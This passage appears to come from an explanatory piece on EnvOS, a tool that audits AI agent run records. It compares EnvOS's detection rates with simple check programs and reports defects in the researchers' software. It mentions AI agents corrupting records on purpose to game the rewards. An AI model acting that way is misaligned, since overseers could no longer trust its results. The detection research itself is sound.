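Much of EnvOS's lead comes from checking more things. The researchers also designed a separate comparison that counted only the kinds of corruption the simple programs were meant to detect. In the clinic test, both methods caught 11 of 12. In the insurance test, EnvOS caught 10 of 12 and the simple program caught 6. A team with less time could get a good part of the benefit from a short program that checks when the change happened and what the agent submitted.

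Kadu and colleagues have not used EnvOS for training. If someone had, the 12 corrupted records it accepted would have produced untrustworthy rewards. Ordinary runs are rarely as damaged as records that an AI agent has corrupted on purpose, so the error rate in use should be much lower, though not zero. While building and auditing EnvOS, the researchers found 11 defects in their own software, including errors in timing, delivery and scoring. They found seven of these only after the faulty code had given a verdict on a model's run.
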